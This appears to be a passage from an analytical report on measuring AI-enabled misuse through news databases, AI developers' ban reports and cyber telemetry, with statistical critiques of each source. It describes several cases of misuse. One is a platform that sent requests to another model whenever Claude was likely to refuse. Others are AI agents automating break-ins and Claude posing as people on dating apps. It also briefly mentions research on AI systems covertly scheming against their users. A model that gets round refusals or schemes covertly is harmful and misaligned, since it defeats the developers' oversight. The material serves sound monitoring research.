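No one can run the same test on misuse, because there is no complete record of it. Companies must report some cyber incidents to regulators, but Mengesha and colleagues found no source that sorts financial firms' data breaches by how much AI was involved.

Media records of AI misuse are probably less complete than those of robotaxi collisions. Robotaxis collide on public streets, and their operators have permits and a legal duty to report. Fraudsters hide, their victims may never learn that AI was involved, and a short campaign may end before anyone notices it. However, many of the Californian collisions were presumably too minor to be news, while a scam that impersonates a prime minister is newsworthy almost anywhere. News coverage could be fairly complete for impersonations of famous people and almost nonexistent for malware written with AI.

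The figures of 0.123 and 0.062 therefore can't be applied to misuse. But news reports failed to track harm even where the operators were known and reporting was compulsory, so anyone who uses such reports to track hidden harm should have to show that they work.

### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Abraham and colleagues also tried to correct media counts for late reporting and for changes in exposure and media attention. They applied the corrections to 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. The corrected series can't be checked for accuracy because there is no official count of deepfakes.

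Nowcasting, a method from disease surveillance, corrects for late reporting by dividing each recent count by the share of cases normally reported by that point. If 20% of a month's incidents are usually reported before the month ends, and the database shows six so far, the estimate is 6/0.2, or 30. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months. The researchers therefore corrected only the last four months, multiplying the counts by at most five.

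Nowcasting corrects for late reports but not for incidents that are never reported. It estimates delays from incidents that did reach the database, so a fraud that no newspaper covers doesn't affect the correction. The method also assumes that delays stay the same, but before 2019 they often lasted years, and old cases still turn up. The incidents Atherton listed in mid-2026 include one that the database dates to January 2020, in which a British man lost £140,000 to a deepfake advertisement. Multiplying the latest month's count by five also magnifies random variation, since one extra report adds five incidents to the estimate.

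For exposure, there is no equivalent of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars instead. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a star is a bookmark that a user gives to a project. They added up the stars of eight popular projects for swapping faces or cloning voices, and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months because tools become outdated. They then combined this index with media attention, for which they used worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", in one regression:

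log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

Here t is time, and the regression estimates a and the b's from the data. The last term makes the expected number of incidents proportional to exposure. The researchers call the gap between the logarithms of the observed and expected numbers of incidents "excess risk".

Stars are a poor measure of opportunity for crime because they reflect the interest of programmers, who are presumably mostly not criminals, and exclude commercial services. The choice of measure can determine the result. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet excess risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so fast. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger had returned to normal.

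A more basic problem is that dividing by the number of deepfake tools removes part of the uplift we want to measure, because the spread of those tools is part of AI's effect. If the number of tools doubles and deepfake frauds double as a result, the rate per tool stays flat even though AI caused the entire increase. For U, exposure should be something like the number of people fraudsters could reach.

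The size of the correction for media attention is very uncertain. The model predicted 88% more incidents when searches were one standard deviation higher, but the standard error implies a 95% range from about 15% fewer incidents to four times as many. Searches for "deepfake" may also rise because a serious case has just occurred, as with the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. The correction would then remove some of the real harm from the estimate along with the effect of publicity.

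After these adjustments, excess risk shifted up in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, although the raw counts did not surge until 2023. Abraham and colleagues attribute the shift to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but in their appendix they link Roop to an explosion of deepfakes in 2023. The date of the shift also depends on the analysis. It moves to February 2022 or September 2021 when they use different rates of decay for the stars, and when they divide the series more finely, the main jump falls in January 2023.

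The regression may also hide the effect it is meant to find. The expected number already includes a smooth time trend, so steady growth in deepfake crime would largely disappear from the excess. The only pattern that appears in all the variations is a low level in the early years and a higher one later. That pattern is believable, but the researchers acknowledge that part of the contrast may come from thin coverage before 2023.

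### Expert judgement of the phase

Abraham and colleagues accept that no statistical model can determine the phase of a harm from news reports alone. They propose giving the reports and the models' output to a panel of experts, who would add what they know about the technology and its use. Health agencies did something similar during COVID-19, when they had to declare phases from incomplete case counts.

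They demonstrate the approach on self-driving cars. They set aside the Tesla cases, focus on California, and read the remaining reports to identify three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, Google's self-driving project, in February 2016; Cruise's arrival in June 2022; and its exit in October 2023. They conclude that someone who knows the field can make "grounded declarations of incident risk".

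This is an illustration rather than a test, because the researchers convened no panel and did the reasoning themselves while also having the California data. As they note, the turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. They also argue that assigning a phase properly requires a rate. The reports don't include exposure, so the experts would have to supply it from their own knowledge.

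That would be harder for misuse, because criminals don't announce when they enter a market. Experts could still reasonably judge that deepfake fraud has gone from rare to common, but they could not tell from these data whether it doubled last year or how much of it would have happened without AI.

Such judgements can also gain authority quickly. Abraham and colleagues recall a post on the AI Incident Database's blog in early 2026 that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran a headline reporting that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

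### Better sources and narrower questions

Instead of relying on news reports, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for transcripts of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not share. In *Scheming in the wild*, they object that journalists prefer novel and emotive stories with a human angle or a measurable harm such as a death, and that cases can take months to reach a database. These criticisms also apply to misuse, but searching X probably wouldn't solve the problem there. The method depends on users posting their conversations, which someone who catches a chatbot lying may want to do, but a fraudster who got useful help from one has every reason to avoid.

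Mengesha and colleagues still use the news databases, but only to set a lower bound on harm. They begin with a monitoring question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, from official records if possible and otherwise by combining partial sources or asking experts.

Self-driving cars are again the clearest example. Mandatory reports to the US road safety regulator list 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", and would call it "escalating" if the rate had risen along with the mileage. They have two other labels for cases where exposure (here, mileage) falls, and use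 "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too poor to tell.

Both misuse questions they work through in detail are unclassifiable. One is how many US residents exposed to deepfake investment scams lose money. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but some entries cover many victims. The estimated number of people harmed was between 13 and 1,101 in 2024 and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, but its annual report had no section on AI before that year, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The number of people exposed to the scams is also unknown.

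The other question concerns AI-enabled attacks on large financial organisations. The database had one match in the first period and two in the second. The underlying difficulty, as Mengesha and colleagues put it, is that "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported".

Comparing two periods would cancel out steady biases in reporting if the detection probability, p, stayed the same, but faster campaigns can lower p.

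The wording of the question also matters. The question about financial organisations is what share of those attacked with AI suffer a breach. If AI triples the number of organisations attacked and the share that suffer a breach halves, breaches rise by 50%, but the label is "mitigating" because the harm per attack has fallen. To measure uplift, a monitoring question would have to cover breaches at all large financial organisations, whether or not the attackers used AI, and researchers would have to compare the answer with an estimate for the same organisations without AI.

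## What AI developers' abuse reports and ban data show

Journalists usually can't tell whether a criminal used AI, but the company that runs the model often can, because it has a record of what the criminal typed and what the model answered. Several AI developers publish accounts of the misuse they find, and these accounts are among the most detailed evidence of how criminals and governments use AI. But they cover only cases that the developer noticed, understood and chose to publish. They are most reliable about the part of each case that took place on the developer's own service.

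### How a case gets into a report

Developers find some cases through classifiers, programs that check conversations for signs of abuse. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Other cases begin with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

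The meaning of a case count depends on how the cases started. A classifier catches what it was trained to look for, so the count can jump after an update. Tips mostly concern operations that someone outside the company has already noticed, so they add few that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Investigators then try to find out who is behind an account and what else is part of the same operation, which can greatly change the size of a case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much broader operation around a self-described expert community in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work. Anthropic linked 29 accounts to one person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news. An analyst counting banned accounts would have recorded 29 cases instead of one.

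Finally, the developer bans the accounts, often alerts the authorities or other companies, and decides what to publish. Anthropic is highly selective at this last step. It warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse," and its September 2026 report gives 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to hacking, and four to scams and fraud. By contrast, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up most of the malicious incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's news-based tracker. Neither proportion measures how common fraud is, because journalists look for victims with a story to tell and Anthropic looks for techniques and actors it hasn't described before.

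The number of published cases also depends on how many investigations a team can finish. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's own total as 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or one a month. If a team can complete 12 investigations a year and the number of operations it could detect rises from 20 to 60, the team will still publish 12, and the published count won't show the increase.

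### The newest reports compared

Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involve hacking, influence operations, fraud, surveillance, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (covertly collecting a model's answers to train a rival model). Some of these cases don't belong in a count of harmful campaigns. For example, Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm.

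OpenAI publishes shorter reports on fewer cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced posts about American data centres and tariffs. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian operation that controlled a research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under false names. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a fraud case, in which a fake dating agency run from Cambodia targeted young men in Indonesia.

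Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers developments since May, including misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own model, Gemini. For the May edition, Google drew partly on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that organisations hire after a break-in. Google can therefore see some attacks from the victim's side, including attacks in which the hackers never used Gemini. One case in the September edition, which Riley (2026) chose for the headline of *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, took less than six hours. However, organisations that hire Mandiant have already discovered a break-in and can afford expert help, so the attacks Google sees this way are not a representative sample either.

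The evidence of effect differs by type of misuse. For hacking, Anthropic can often see in its own records which systems the attackers entered and what they copied. For influence operations, Anthropic and OpenAI search for the finished posts and articles elsewhere and rate them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six.

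Some omissions protect people, such as when Anthropic withholds the names of the biologists' institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents. The missing totals matter more for measuring uplift. OpenAI's June report doesn't give the number of accounts banned in either of its two groups. An analyst can't turn published cases into a rate without the number of campaigns that investigators considered and the number of users they could have checked.

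### Wide reach with little help from AI

The Breakout Scale measures how far a message travelled, not how much AI helped. OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America Category Five, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. Yet according to Bot Mutiny, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Much of what the research centre published appeared to be the original work of local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

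In a nearly opposite case, an operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite news for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most drew little response from real readers, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. Measuring uplift by reach would suggest that AI helped the Russians far more than the French agency, although the agency relied on it much more heavily.

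Two operations are too few to show a trend, but both companies draw a similar lesson from larger sets of cases. OpenAI finds that operations tend to reach further when real media outlets carry their material than when they rely on fake accounts, and Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters carried the content. Producing content more cheaply with AI doesn't by itself bring an audience.

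AI may still help operators find an audience. One Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles with small and medium-sized outlets after using ChatGPT to polish its English. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told the American broadcaster NPR that AI had made the writing feel authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. How much AI helped depends on what those outlets would have accepted from the same people without it, and a fluent human editor might have polished the articles just as well.

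Low reach also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic writes that it stopped the French operation before the network could build an audience, which would make the low rating a result of the ban. But the sites were already publishing in September 2025, and the report covers only operations Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network had almost three months, if not longer, to find readers. It seems more likely that the network was failing anyway, in which case the ban prevented less harm than the number of articles suggests.

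### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic measures uplift in hacking by speed, scale and depth. Each measure requires two values, such as the hours a theft took with AI and the hours it would have taken without it. Anthropic can measure the first value but has to estimate the second, and it usually gives that estimate in words instead of numbers. The right comparison also differs from case to case.

The hacktivist who worked on stolen keys for a month in the spring of 2026 tracked 42 targets and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The stolen data included details of party donors and members. The hacktivist set up a service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Without AI, the same person might have given up, in which case AI accounts for the whole campaign. Or they might have broken into, say, three of the 14 organisations by hand. The number of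 campaigns would then have been the same, and the uplift would be the other 11 break-ins plus whatever the search service added. Anthropic's records can't show which would have happened, because they begin when the hacktivist already had AI. Evidence of what the hacktivist had managed in earlier years would help more than further details of this campaign.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours belongs to a group already known for large thefts, which could probably have carried out this one without AI. Thieves had software for copying data in bulk long before they had AI, so the fair comparison is with a competent thief who writes such software, not someone who copies files by hand. If that thief would have needed 120 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, AI made the theft about 3.5 times as fast. Whether the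 extra speed caused extra harm depends on how soon the victims would have noticed. If they would have shut the thief out after 60 hours, the slower thief would have got only half the tokens. If they would have noticed nothing for a month, the thief would have got everything either way, and AI saved only labour.

Anthropic's observation that AI agents did nearly all of the work does not establish much uplift. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate matters, and notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The published timings are also a selection. One break-in went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, but a reader can't tell whether that speed is typical or was reported because it was unusually fast.

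It is easier to imagine what a fraud operation would have needed without AI. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people on offer, and the studio advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 fictional characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 169,000 a day. If a paid worker could send 1,000 messages a day (an invented figure), the studio would have needed about 170 more workers each day without Claude.

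That was probably possible, since the studio already employed real people for video calls. If the apps would still have made money after paying these wages, AI raised the studio's profit and left its victims no worse off than they would have been without it. If the wages would have made the business unprofitable or forced it to shrink, AI accounts for some or all of the harm. Determining which is true requires the studio's financial records, which would probably be more informative than the conversations.

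State espionage shows why one number can't describe uplift. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Russia would surely have spied on Ukraine without Claude, so AI probably didn't increase the number of campaigns. But it may have lowered this campaign's detection probability, p, because the actor used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to rebuild any that were recognised.

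### What one developer cannot see

Actors often use several companies' models. OpenAI notes in a summary of its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that they may use different models at different points in their work. The dating studio, for example, used Claude to write its characters' messages and another company's model to suggest replies for the human workers to send. Someone adding up the companies' reports would count such an operation several times if every company involved published it, and would miss it if each saw only a harmless-looking part.

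Refusals can be equally misleading. The developers of the biology platform built it to send a request to a competitor's model whenever Claude was likely to refuse. In Anthropic's records, such a request looks like misuse that the company prevented or that never happened, although the user may have got help from the other model. Losing access to Claude alone would therefore have hindered those users much less than losing access to all AI.

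Developers can't see how people use open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run privately. OpenAI found it ironic that the two Chinese operations in its June report used an American model, because China's strategy for such operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Careful operators have good reason to prefer these models. Those who still appear in American companies' records may be careless or need abilities that open-weight models lack, so they are a poor guide to the operators who use open-weight models.

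Stolen accounts hide the user's identity. According to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google found that the prices of stolen AI accounts on criminal marketplaces more than doubled in 2026. Growing demand among criminals could explain the increase, but so could developers shutting down stolen accounts faster. The biology platform stayed out of view by reaching Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the contents of conversations are not kept. Developers therefore cannot see some misuse even of their own models.

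Developers' reports contain the least information about what happened to the victims. Anthropic writes that its view of an influence operation "ends once it's live". In the dating case, it could count messages and people, but it gives no figure for what those people paid. Developers can fill part of this gap with the actors' own claims, but these are unreliable. The Russian operators in Latin America claimed they had used a forged official email to get schools in Lima to hold events about a Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

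A ban is also weak evidence of when a campaign ended. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans in May 2026, and the chikungunya research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

### What victims never see

Developers' records can still show planning and failed attempts that victims' records miss. Anthropic points out that a social media company usually first sees an influence operation when its posts are already circulating, whereas an AI developer may see the operators choosing targets and drafting their first texts. Breach reports include only discovered attacks, and failed attacks often leave too little trace to be discovered.

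One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to reach it failed. Some of the companies may never have known they were attacked. Such cases matter for uplift because AI may increase the number of attempts long before the number of successes, and the first signs of that would appear in developers' data.

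Anthropic's biology section also reports a rare search with a defined scope. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. The result still depends on how well Anthropic can recognise those institutions' accounts. But someone could repeat the search a year later and compare the two numbers, which is impossible with a selection of the most notable cases. A random audit of usage would extend this approach.

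Evidence about preparation is limited because plans may never lead to harm. Suppose a developer's bans stop 100 campaigns at the planning stage. If the actors would have abandoned 90 of them anyway, the bans prevented at most ten campaigns, and fewer if some of the actors switched to another model.

### 832 banned accounts

Identifying a trend requires data on many actors, collected in the same way over time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each user had done, and the researchers matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

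The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, and Guru and colleagues don't give the total. They chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques used. A user who asked for one malicious program and left after ten minutes would probably not qualify. The selection therefore favours long and busy use, much as length-biased sampling does. This makes the typical banned user look more versatile than they were.

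Most actors used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832, 574 (69%) used it to develop tools, mainly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading between machines inside a network they had already entered). Some of the rest may have used another model for the later stages, and others may have lost their accounts before they got that far, so these figures don't show that they managed those stages without AI.

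Each account also has a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about the actor |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 30 | Classifier scores, and investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences of AI's involvement |

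Guru and colleagues' score does not account for what the actor would have done without AI, although they treat a high score as a sign that AI helped the actor a great deal. An expert spy with clear intent and good cover could collect most of the 35 threat points for qualities unrelated to Claude. A beginner whom Claude enabled to commit a small fraud might score lower despite much greater uplift. The impact part comes closest to measuring uplift because it concerns consequences "attributable to AI's involvement", but it includes possible consequences as well as actual ones and rests partly on investigators' judgement.

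The researchers checked whether the actors' skill, which Claude itself graded, dominated the score. When they left skill out, the ranking of the accounts hardly changed. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on Claude's grades, but this doesn't show that it reflects uplift.

### Did the actors become more dangerous?

The share of the accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more actors are using AI for hacking and that their actions carry more risk. The first claim doesn't follow from these percentages, because a share can rise while the total falls. The second depends on whether accounts entered the dataset in the same way in both halves, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

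The size of the improvement that would explain everything is easy to calculate with odds, the number of higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one. In the first half the odds were 33.5/66.5, or 0.504. In the second they were 56.1/43.9, or 1.278. The odds in the dataset depend on the true odds and on how likely each kind of account is to get in:

observed odds = true odds × (p for higher-risk accounts / p for low-risk accounts)

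The observed odds rose by a factor of about 2.5 (1.278/0.504). A 2.5-fold increase in higher-risk accounts' chance of entering the dataset, relative to that of low-risk accounts, could produce the whole rise with no change in the population.

For example, suppose that in each half of the year there were really 1,000 higher-risk accounts and 2,000 low-risk ones. In the first half, 10% of each group enter the dataset, giving 100 higher-risk and 200 low-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share is 33%. In the second half, Anthropic gets better at finding higher-risk accounts, and 25% of them enter the dataset, while the rate for low-risk accounts stays at 10%. The data for that half contain 250 higher-risk and 200 low-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share is 56%.

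Smaller changes in detection would explain part of the rise. The next table assumes that the true share in the first half was the observed 33.5%.

| Change in the relative chance that a higher-risk account enters the dataset | True higher-risk share in the second half |
|---|---|
| Halved | 72% |
| No change | 56% |
| 1.5-fold | 46% |
| 2-fold | 39% |
| 2.5-fold | 34% |
| 3-fold | 30% |

The top row matters too. If dangerous actors learned to hide better, the true rise was larger than the published one.

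Several smaller changes could produce a 2.5-fold change in half a year, because p covers every step from the first alarm to the choice of accounts for the study. Improvements of 36% each in detection, investigation and the amount of detail would be enough, since 1.36 × 1.36 × 1.36 is about 2.5. But if Anthropic was already catching and documenting more than about 40% of higher-risk accounts in the first half, their chance of inclusion could not have risen 2.5-fold, because it can't exceed 100%. The rest of the change would have had to come from a falling chance for low-risk accounts, for instance because investigators had less time to write them up. Anthropic could narrow the question considerably by publishing how many accounts it flagged, investigated and left out in each half, by level of risk.

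Guru and colleagues also point to changes in what the actors did. In the second half, looking up user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more frequent and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent, while tool development fell by 12%. These changes suggest a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they come from the same accounts, so better detection of active intruders would also produce them.

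They are also small compared with the jump in the share of higher-risk accounts, and the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. One explanation is that many scores lie close to the boundary between low and medium risk. If, for illustration, the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average increase of just under six points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. A modest change in the actors, or in how the classifiers that feed into the score rate them, can therefore produce a large change in the share of accounts above a cut-off.

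Some real increase in risk seems likely, since more capable models can do more for the same user, but its size is unknown. The same comparison will be harder to interpret in future because Anthropic has used the findings to adjust its classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors. If this works, the share of such actors among banned accounts should rise again even if the population does not change.

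### Familiar techniques, unknown volume

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report analysed 793 of these actors. The median actor used AI for about 15 techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved uncommon techniques. Verizon had eleven months of data, and Guru and colleagues later added a twelfth. If that is the only difference between the two datasets, the extra month added only 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 in the other months. Perhaps investigators had not yet documented all of the latest cases.

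Verizon's result suggests that AI is not mainly giving attackers abilities that hardly anyone had before. If it were, uncommon techniques should make up more of what they do with it. OpenAI reached a similar view a year earlier, writing in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster.

Verizon's figure does not measure volume. Suppose attackers use techniques 10,000 times in a year, and 240 of those uses involve an uncommon technique. If AI lets them do everything twice as often, the totals become 20,000 and 480, and the uncommon share is still 2.4%. Harm could double without changing Verizon's figure. For an organisation with weak defences, a familiar attack that more people can now carry out may be more dangerous than a new one.

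Even the evidence on novelty has a gap, because MITRE's catalogue lists techniques but not ways of combining them. The highest-scoring actor in the dataset, with a score of 100, was the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It used only 30 techniques, a number that Guru and colleagues also found among many medium-risk actors. The group stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack and made many of the decisions, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

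Anthropic's September report likewise found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. It argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack without much changing the potential gain, so targets that were hardly worth the effort become profitable. If that is right, break-ins should grow fastest among smaller and less lucrative organisations. Ban data can't confirm this because they are organised by attacker and omit most victims.

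## What cyber telemetry measures

Unlike AI developers, victims and the companies that protect them see attacks from the target's side. Much of their data is telemetry, which security systems record automatically, such as blocked emails, network connections and malware alerts. The rest comes from written investigations of break-ins. These sources cover far more attacks than AI developers' reports do, and some go back to before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they could help show whether AI has increased the number of attacks. But they rarely contain a reliable sign that an attacker used AI, and each counts something different.

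### What creates a record

| Source | What triggers a record | When | Who is covered | Can it show AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach collections | A contributor submits a case, or a victim or criminal makes it public | Often months after the event | Contributors' clients and publicly known victims | Rarely |
| Incident-response records | A victim hires investigators | After discovery | Organisations that noticed a break-in and can pay for help | Sometimes, if the intruder left AI tools or prompts behind |
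| Email filters | A message matches the filter's criteria | On arrival | The filter's customers | Only by inference from the text |
| Decoy servers (honeypots) | Anyone contacts the decoy | At once | Mostly attackers who scan widely | Rarely |
| Lists of exploited flaws | An agency accepts evidence that attackers use a flaw | Days to years after first use | Flaws, not victims | No |
| Mandatory reports | An organisation decides that an incident meets a legal threshold | Hours or days after that | Organisations subject to the law | Only if the form asks |

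Filters and decoys record attempts, while breach collections and incident responders mostly record successes, and the two can move in opposite directions. The security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives a 141% rise in spam during 2025. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the share of intrusions that began with email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in the same year. Attackers turned instead to phone calls, which Mandiant thinks automated defences are worse at stopping. If AI doubles the number of phishing emails and filters stop all the additional ones, an email company will record twice as many attempts, but incident responders will see no increase in intrusions.

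Mandatory reports should be the most complete, because the law, rather than a business relationship, determines who must report. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after judging it material. The European Union's NIS2 directive set a 24-hour limit for a first warning of a significant incident. Both deadlines start only after someone has noticed the attack, so undiscovered campaigns are missing here too. Neither rule requires victims to state whether the attackers used AI, and most victims would not know. The reports can also overstate the damage. Mandiant points out that a victim without adequate logs may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

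Reporting duties also affect datasets built from voluntary contributions. In Verizon's data for 2026, 96% of healthcare incidents were confirmed data breaches (1,438 of 1,492), compared with 34% in finance (1,300 of 3,809). Verizon warns that differences in reporting requirements can affect comparisons between industries. If hospitals must report leaks of patient data but not attacks that leaked nothing, most of their recorded incidents will be breaches, whatever the attackers do.

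### Software flaws in Verizon's breach collection

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the broadest collections, covering more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, of which over 22,000 were breaches. Nearly a hundred contributors supplied cases, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which someone without authorisation is confirmed to have obtained data. According to the notes on method, the data run from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, so the newest cases were more than six months old when the report came out in May 2026.

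Verizon found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making flaws the most common first step, ahead of stolen passwords. The 31% is a share of about 20,000 breaches, which exclude those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), ties the 31% figure to AI, which it says is "accelerating attacks from months to hours". The evidence for this link is weak. The DBIR's data on criminals' use of AI come from accounts that Anthropic banned, not from the breaches, and its discussion of the 31% is mostly about patching, which means installing fixes for known flaws.

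Patching got worse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Among more than 13,000 organisations, the share of these flaws that were completely fixed fell from 38% to 26%, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. One reason is that the median organisation had more of these flaws to fix, with 16 in 2025 compared with 11 in 2024.

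A second dataset in the report counts each flaw on each machine, which gives an idea of how much attackers' opportunities grew. It recorded about 296 million cases in 2024 and 527 million in 2025, in a similar number of organisations. After four weeks, 27% of the 2024 cases and 35% of the 2025 cases were still open. That is about 80 million open cases in 2024 and 184 million in 2025, or 2.3 times as many. Attackers with the same skills and tools as before would have found many more ways in. AI may still have contributed indirectly by helping people discover some of the additional flaws, but both defenders and criminals discover flaws.

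Verizon also changed how it collects cases, taking on new contributors and expanding its bulk collection of victims from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Such campaigns often exploit a single flaw in widely used software. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 breaches, 200 of which began with a software flaw. If the next year is identical except that the collectors add 160 victims of one campaign that exploited a flaw, the share of breaches that began with a flaw rises from 20% to 31% (360 of 1,160), even though the number of campaigns rises by only one.

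The share of breaches that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon began to list pretexting, in which a criminal deceives someone with an invented story, as a separate first step. Without this change, the share would have been 16%. Software flaws would still have been the most common first step, but by a smaller margin.

Mandiant's records also cast doubt on AI as the main cause. Flaws have been attackers' most common way in since 2020, well before criminals could use ChatGPT, and their share was 32% in 2025. AI may have added to the rise in Verizon's figures, but a breakdown of attackers' first steps can't show how much.

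### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was about nine days when the organisation itself noticed the intruder and 25 when an outside party did, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports.

Mandiant attributes the increase in median dwell time largely to the mix of cases it handled. Cases involving espionage or North Koreans hired under false identities had a median dwell time of 122 days, and there were enough of them to raise the overall median. Espionage groups' share of the groups Mandiant observed doubled from 8% to 16%. This change could have raised the median even if no group had changed its behaviour, so the increase is not by itself evidence that intruders are getting stealthier, whether through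 AI or otherwise.

Any average of this kind also leaves out the intruders nobody has found. Suppose investigators find five of ten intruders, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, and the other five stay hidden. The median dwell time is six days. The next year is the same, except that a better search also finds three of the hidden intruders, each after 200 days. The median rises to nine days because the defenders improved, and it might have fallen if their search had got worse.

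Attackers sometimes end the dwell time themselves by informing the victim. This happened in 14% of Mandiant's investigations, and in 44% of those involving ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. In these cases, dwell time measures how long the attackers took to demand money. If AI helped them reach that point in two days instead of six, the median dwell time would fall, and an observer could wrongly conclude that defenders were detecting intrusions sooner.

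The longest intrusions are hard to date. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intrusions using the malicious program BRICKSTORM that lasted almost 400 days, while organisations commonly delete their logs after 90. Investigators who can't tell when an intrusion began know only its minimum length, as with a campaign that a ban cuts short.

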